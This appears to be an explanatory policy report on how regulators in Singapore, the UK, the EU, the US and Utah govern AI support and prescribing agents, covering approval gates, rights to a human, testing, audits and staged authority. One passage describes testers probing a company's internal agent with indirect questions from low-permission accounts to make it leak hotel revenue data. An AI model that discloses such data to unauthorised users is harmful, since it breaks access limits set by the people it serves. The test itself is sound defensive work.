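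Singapore has the most detailed advice on building an agent. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Singapore has also proposed guidelines for financial institutions that cover agents.

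US insurance supervision relies on documents. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI that many states have since issued. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for managing their AI, including systems they buy, and examiners can ask to see it. It sets out what regulators expect under existing insurance law and creates no new offences.

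### How the texts treat the three guardrails

| Text | Status | Limits on authority | Access to a person | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA guidance | Explains binding law | None specified | No explicit right, but firms must not make it difficult for customers to use their legal rights | None specified, though monitoring depends on them |
| FCA regimes, as Mills describes them | Binding | The firm chooses its limits and must be able to show control | Firms may need people for complex or sensitive issues | Enough to show outcomes and reasonable steps |
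| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Minimum access, preferably enforced by software | A human contact point | Complete logs that keep every failure |
| EU law | Binding | None specific to ordinary support | For some financial contracts and automated decisions | The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems |
| US insurance bulletin | Expectations under binding law | The insurer's own controls, in proportion to risk | No general right | Documents for examiners |
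| Utah's agreements | Binding on participants | A fixed list of tasks and medicines | At any point, without a reason | Monthly reports that the state audits |

The advice on limiting agents from Singapore's IMDA matches the experimental evidence on gates. IMDA advises firms to block a forbidden tool in software instead of telling the agent not to use it. It also recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and refusing them by default if nobody is available to approve them.

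Human approval can become a formality, so the framework suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals. A very low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without reading it, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If an agent is wrong in 1% of cases, even a perfect reviewer has about a 13% chance of finding nothing to reject in 200 cases. A firm can tell careful reviewers from careless ones by adding some known errors to the queue, with software that stops those errors from taking effect if they are approved.

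The framework's advice on customers is less convincing. It suggests firms might ask users to double-check all the information an agent gives them, but the tribunal in the Air Canada case saw no reason why customers should have to.

### Whether customers can insist on a person

Most rights to reach a human worker cover only some firms or some kinds of request. Spain has one of the broadest. Its customer service law of December 2025 applies to large companies and to suppliers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications. These firms may not rely solely on automated systems, and their customers can ask for a person. The firms have until late December 2026 to adapt.

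EU law gives customers two narrower rights. When a firm uses online tools such as chatbots, a directive on financial services sold at a distance lets a customer ask for a person before she signs a contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. Member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026. A customer disputing a card payment already has a contract, so her right may depend on what counts as justified.

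The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions made entirely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects. When a firm is allowed to make such decisions, it must usually let the customer ask for a person to intervene. An agent that rejects an insurance claim on its own might fall under this rule, but one that gives a customer the wrong deadline probably would not, because it has not made a decision about the customer.

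Customers in the United States appear to have no general federal right to reach a human worker. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require firms to disclose their use of AI in customer service and transfer customers on request to a person in the US.

Customers gain little from a right to ask for a person if they then wait an hour. Spain's law addresses this by requiring companies to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. This requirement is much easier to check than a duty to provide suitable support, because phone systems already record waiting times. But a firm could meet the target with staff who have no power to correct a wrong decision, so a regulator should also ask how often staff solve the customer's problem.

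### What firms can offer as proof

The CMA mentions A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system, and unit tests, which check one function at a time. It also tells firms to use complaints and regular reviews of conversations. It doesn't specify how many conversations to review or how many errors are too many.

IMDA asks for more in its framework. Firms should test the whole workflow as well as the final answer, repeat each test, and vary the wording and conditions. They should check whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and asked for approval when it had to. After a significant change, such as a new model, they may need a full review. These checks would find many of the skipped steps that outcome tests miss, but the framework sets no pass mark either. In its January launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the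 digital ministry, MDDI, promised separate guidelines on testing agents.

Regulators have good reason to avoid a universal error rate. Forgetting to say goodbye and sending $5,000 to a stranger are both errors, so a single rate that counts both would mean little. A bank could also meet a 99% target by giving its agent mostly easy questions. A target that was demanding for the models of early 2026 might be too lenient for the next generation. Mills supports principles partly for this last reason, and firms and other respondents to his review wanted clarification of the existing system rather than a new one.

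The argument against this wording is that firms can interpret "regularly" and "appropriate" very differently. One bank might read 50 conversations a year and another 50,000, and both could say that they monitor their agents. Finding no errors in 50 conversations is consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%. A regulator that sets no minimum may discover the difference only after customers have lost money, and firms that test thoroughly pay for work that their competitors skip.

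Laws already set numerical requirements where the task can be defined precisely. Regulation E gives banks ten business days to investigate a dispute, and Spain limits waiting times. Regulators could also set numerical requirements for testing without choosing one error rate for every agent. They could require companies to test a minimum sample for each serious type of error, use a shared definition of that error, and publish the result. A bank would then report, for instance, that human reviewers had found two missing notices in 3,000 randomly chosen dispute calls. This would be harder to game than an overall success rate, though the bank would still need an outsider to confirm the count.

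### Outside checks

Firms have commercial reasons to describe their agents favourably, so evidence from outsiders can be valuable. The existing checks examine very different things.

| Check | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The FCA's AI Live Testing | A firm's AI system as the firm prepares and begins to use it | Firms that never apply |
| A regulator's audit | Records, reported figures and compliance with agreed conditions | Errors that the records don't show |
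| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation manages its AI | How often a particular agent makes mistakes |
| AIUC-1 certification | An agent's safeguards, including technical tests | Errors outside the tests |
| Insurance | The risk of a claim the insurer would have to pay | Harm that leads to no claim |

The FCA (2026) also runs a Supercharged Sandbox, supported by the chipmaker NVIDIA, for firms at an earlier stage. Firms volunteer for both programmes, so participants may already be more careful than average. Mills wants the FCA to be able to assess AI models itself instead of relying on what firms and suppliers report. But he thinks this work should not become "a certification function", so a firm's participation should not reassure customers the way formal approval would.

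He also recommends that the FCA use AI to find patterns across firms. Suppose 40 banks use the same model, and each normally gets about 100 complaints a month about disputes, with totals commonly varying by about ten. If an update adds five complaints at each bank, none of them will notice. Across all 40, however, the update adds 200 complaints to a total that normally varies by about 63, so a regulator that received the figures promptly could see the problem.

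ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor checks whether the firm has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and set up procedures to review its systems. The auditor can find, for example, that nobody at a bank is responsible for the agent. But the auditor can confirm that the bank tests its agent every month without having to measure how often the agent leaves out a notice.

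AIUC-1 is more specific to agents. The standard covers security, safety, reliability and data protection, among other areas, and requires repeated technical tests. A firm buying a certified agent should still ask which tests the agent passed, because the firm's policies and tools may differ from those in the tests. The standard's developer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. This gives it a reason to avoid risky agents, but it also has a reason to sell more certificates.

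An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to investigate the agent before setting a price. It can require limits on what the agent is allowed to do, or charge more if the firm doesn't set them. But insurers learn mainly from claims, so they hear little about mistakes that customers don't notice. A firm's existing policy also may not cover its agent. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

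IMDA's framework includes an example of a more direct check. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, would reveal information to staff who weren't entitled to it. The testers logged in to seven accounts with different permissions and asked increasingly indirect questions. In one case, they used an account limited to property data to ask about a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. A bank could hire testers to run the same test with two customers' accounts.

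No published study appears to show that any of these checks reduces a support agent's errors. Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones would not settle the question, because careful firms may be more likely to seek certification. A regulator with more applicants than it can handle could choose at random which firms to examine first. Before examining the rest, it could have reviewers measure errors in live conversations at both groups of firms.

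### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone furthest in requiring evidence before an AI system gets more authority. Its pilots concern prescriptions, not customer support, but the same method could work for an agent that files disputes or issues refunds.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions. The regulator responsible for that field must also sign the agreement. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, clinicians normally start by checking an AI system's work before it affects patients. The system must agree with them at a set rate before it moves to lighter monitoring.

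In October 2026 Utah approved a one-year pilot for Nolla Health, whose AI can diagnose mild acne and prescribe topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

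By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 3% if physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, and about 0.6% if they found none in the first 500. The same method gives the probability that an agent handles that many cases without an error.

| Cases in a row without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of this record if 1% of cases go wrong | Chance if 0.1% go wrong |
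|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero | 5% |

An agent that makes a mistake in one case in 100 would have a better than one-in-three chance of completing the first stage of 100 cases without an error. By the 500th case, it would almost certainly have made one. But a rule that allowed no errors in 500 cases would also stop about four in ten agents that go wrong only once in 1,000. Requiring a minimum agreement rate instead would let more good agents through but give weaker assurance. For example, two disagreements in the first 100 cases would leave an upper bound of about 6% on the true disagreement rate.

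The second stage gives the patient less protection than the first, because the physician reviews the decision after the AI has made it. An agent that gets through the first stage with no errors could still have an error rate of up to 3%, which would mean about 12 mistakes in the next 400 cases. Most of those mistakes would probably do little harm, because the pilot covers only a short list of acne creams. The state limits the potential harm in other pilots too, and all of its prescribing pilots so far exclude controlled substances. The office says its general rule is to require more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

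These bounds also assume that the physicians catch every error, but a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may agree too readily. It would be better if some physicians chose a treatment before seeing the recommendation. Even then, agreement wouldn't show that the patient got better.

### What changed in an earlier pilot

Doctronic, the first company in Utah's programme to renew prescriptions, originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total to reach its second stage. The state later changed this to 250 in each group of medicines. A combined count could hide poor performance on one group, such as antidepressants, if the system handled others well. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, each would have had only 25 cases, and 25 cases without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as about 11%. With 250 error-free cases in each group, that upper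 limit falls to 1.2%.

After a group passes the first stage, physicians check about 10% of its renewals at random, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. How soon they would notice a problem depends on the number of renewals. With 1,000 renewals a month, physicians would check 100. If an update made 2% of renewals wrong, they would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one error within a month. About 20 patients would have received a wrong renewal by then. If only one renewal in 1,000 were wrong, the chance of seeing an error would be about 10% each month.

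When the state announced the pilot, the Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Agreeing on a treatment plan is a different task from deciding whether a renewal is safe.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Eric Bressman, a physician and researcher, called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals. The state has also removed two medicines from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

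The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating fewer cases to humans. Companies must treat escalation as the system working correctly, and a patient can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason. By contrast, a contract that pays a supplier for each conversation its agent completes without a human worker rewards the supplier for escalating less.

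The companies send monthly reports, and the office checks the key figures itself. The companies must carry insurance that covers AI-related harm or set aside their own money for it. A company that insures itself can still compensate a patient, but no outside insurer has examined the risk. Patients keep their normal right to sue, and every prescription carries a licensed physician's name.

The agreements are public, so outsiders can see the required measures. No published study appears to compare patients' health with and without these systems, so the pilots are better evidence that staged approval is practical than that it makes care safer.

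### Widening a support agent's authority in stages

A bank could use similar stages for disputed payments. At first, a person would read the whole trace, not just the finished dispute, and approve each case before the software filed it.

At five minutes per trace, 100 reviews take about eight hours and 500 take about 42, so the early stages take little staff time for any large bank. But 500 clean cases may not be enough for a bank with 50,000 disputes a month, because an error rate of 0.6% would mean 300 mishandled disputes. Such a bank might want 3,000 clean cases, which would take 250 hours to review and lower the upper bound to 50 mishandled disputes a month.

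The bank should count each type of action separately, as Utah now does with groups of medicines. Five hundred correct card freezes show very little about how well the agent handles disputes. Some actions may never need the last stage. The software company Dayos, one of the examples in IMDA's framework, sorts IT support requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles password resets alone, needs an engineer's approval for moderately risky changes, and doesn't touch security settings. A bank could likewise let its agent freeze cards after a short trial but always require a person to approve a change of address.

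Moving an agent back a stage should be as easy as moving it forward. After a change to the model or the policy text, human workers should approve disputes again until the agent has built a new track record on new cases. The gate can enforce this automatically by linking each permission to the model and policy versions it was granted for.

Someone other than the team responsible for the agent should decide when it moves to the next stage. In Utah, a company can't make that move without the state's approval. At a bank, the compliance department should make the decision, because managers may be under pressure to reduce staff costs. The department should also set the required number of cases and define what counts as an error before the first customer calls.
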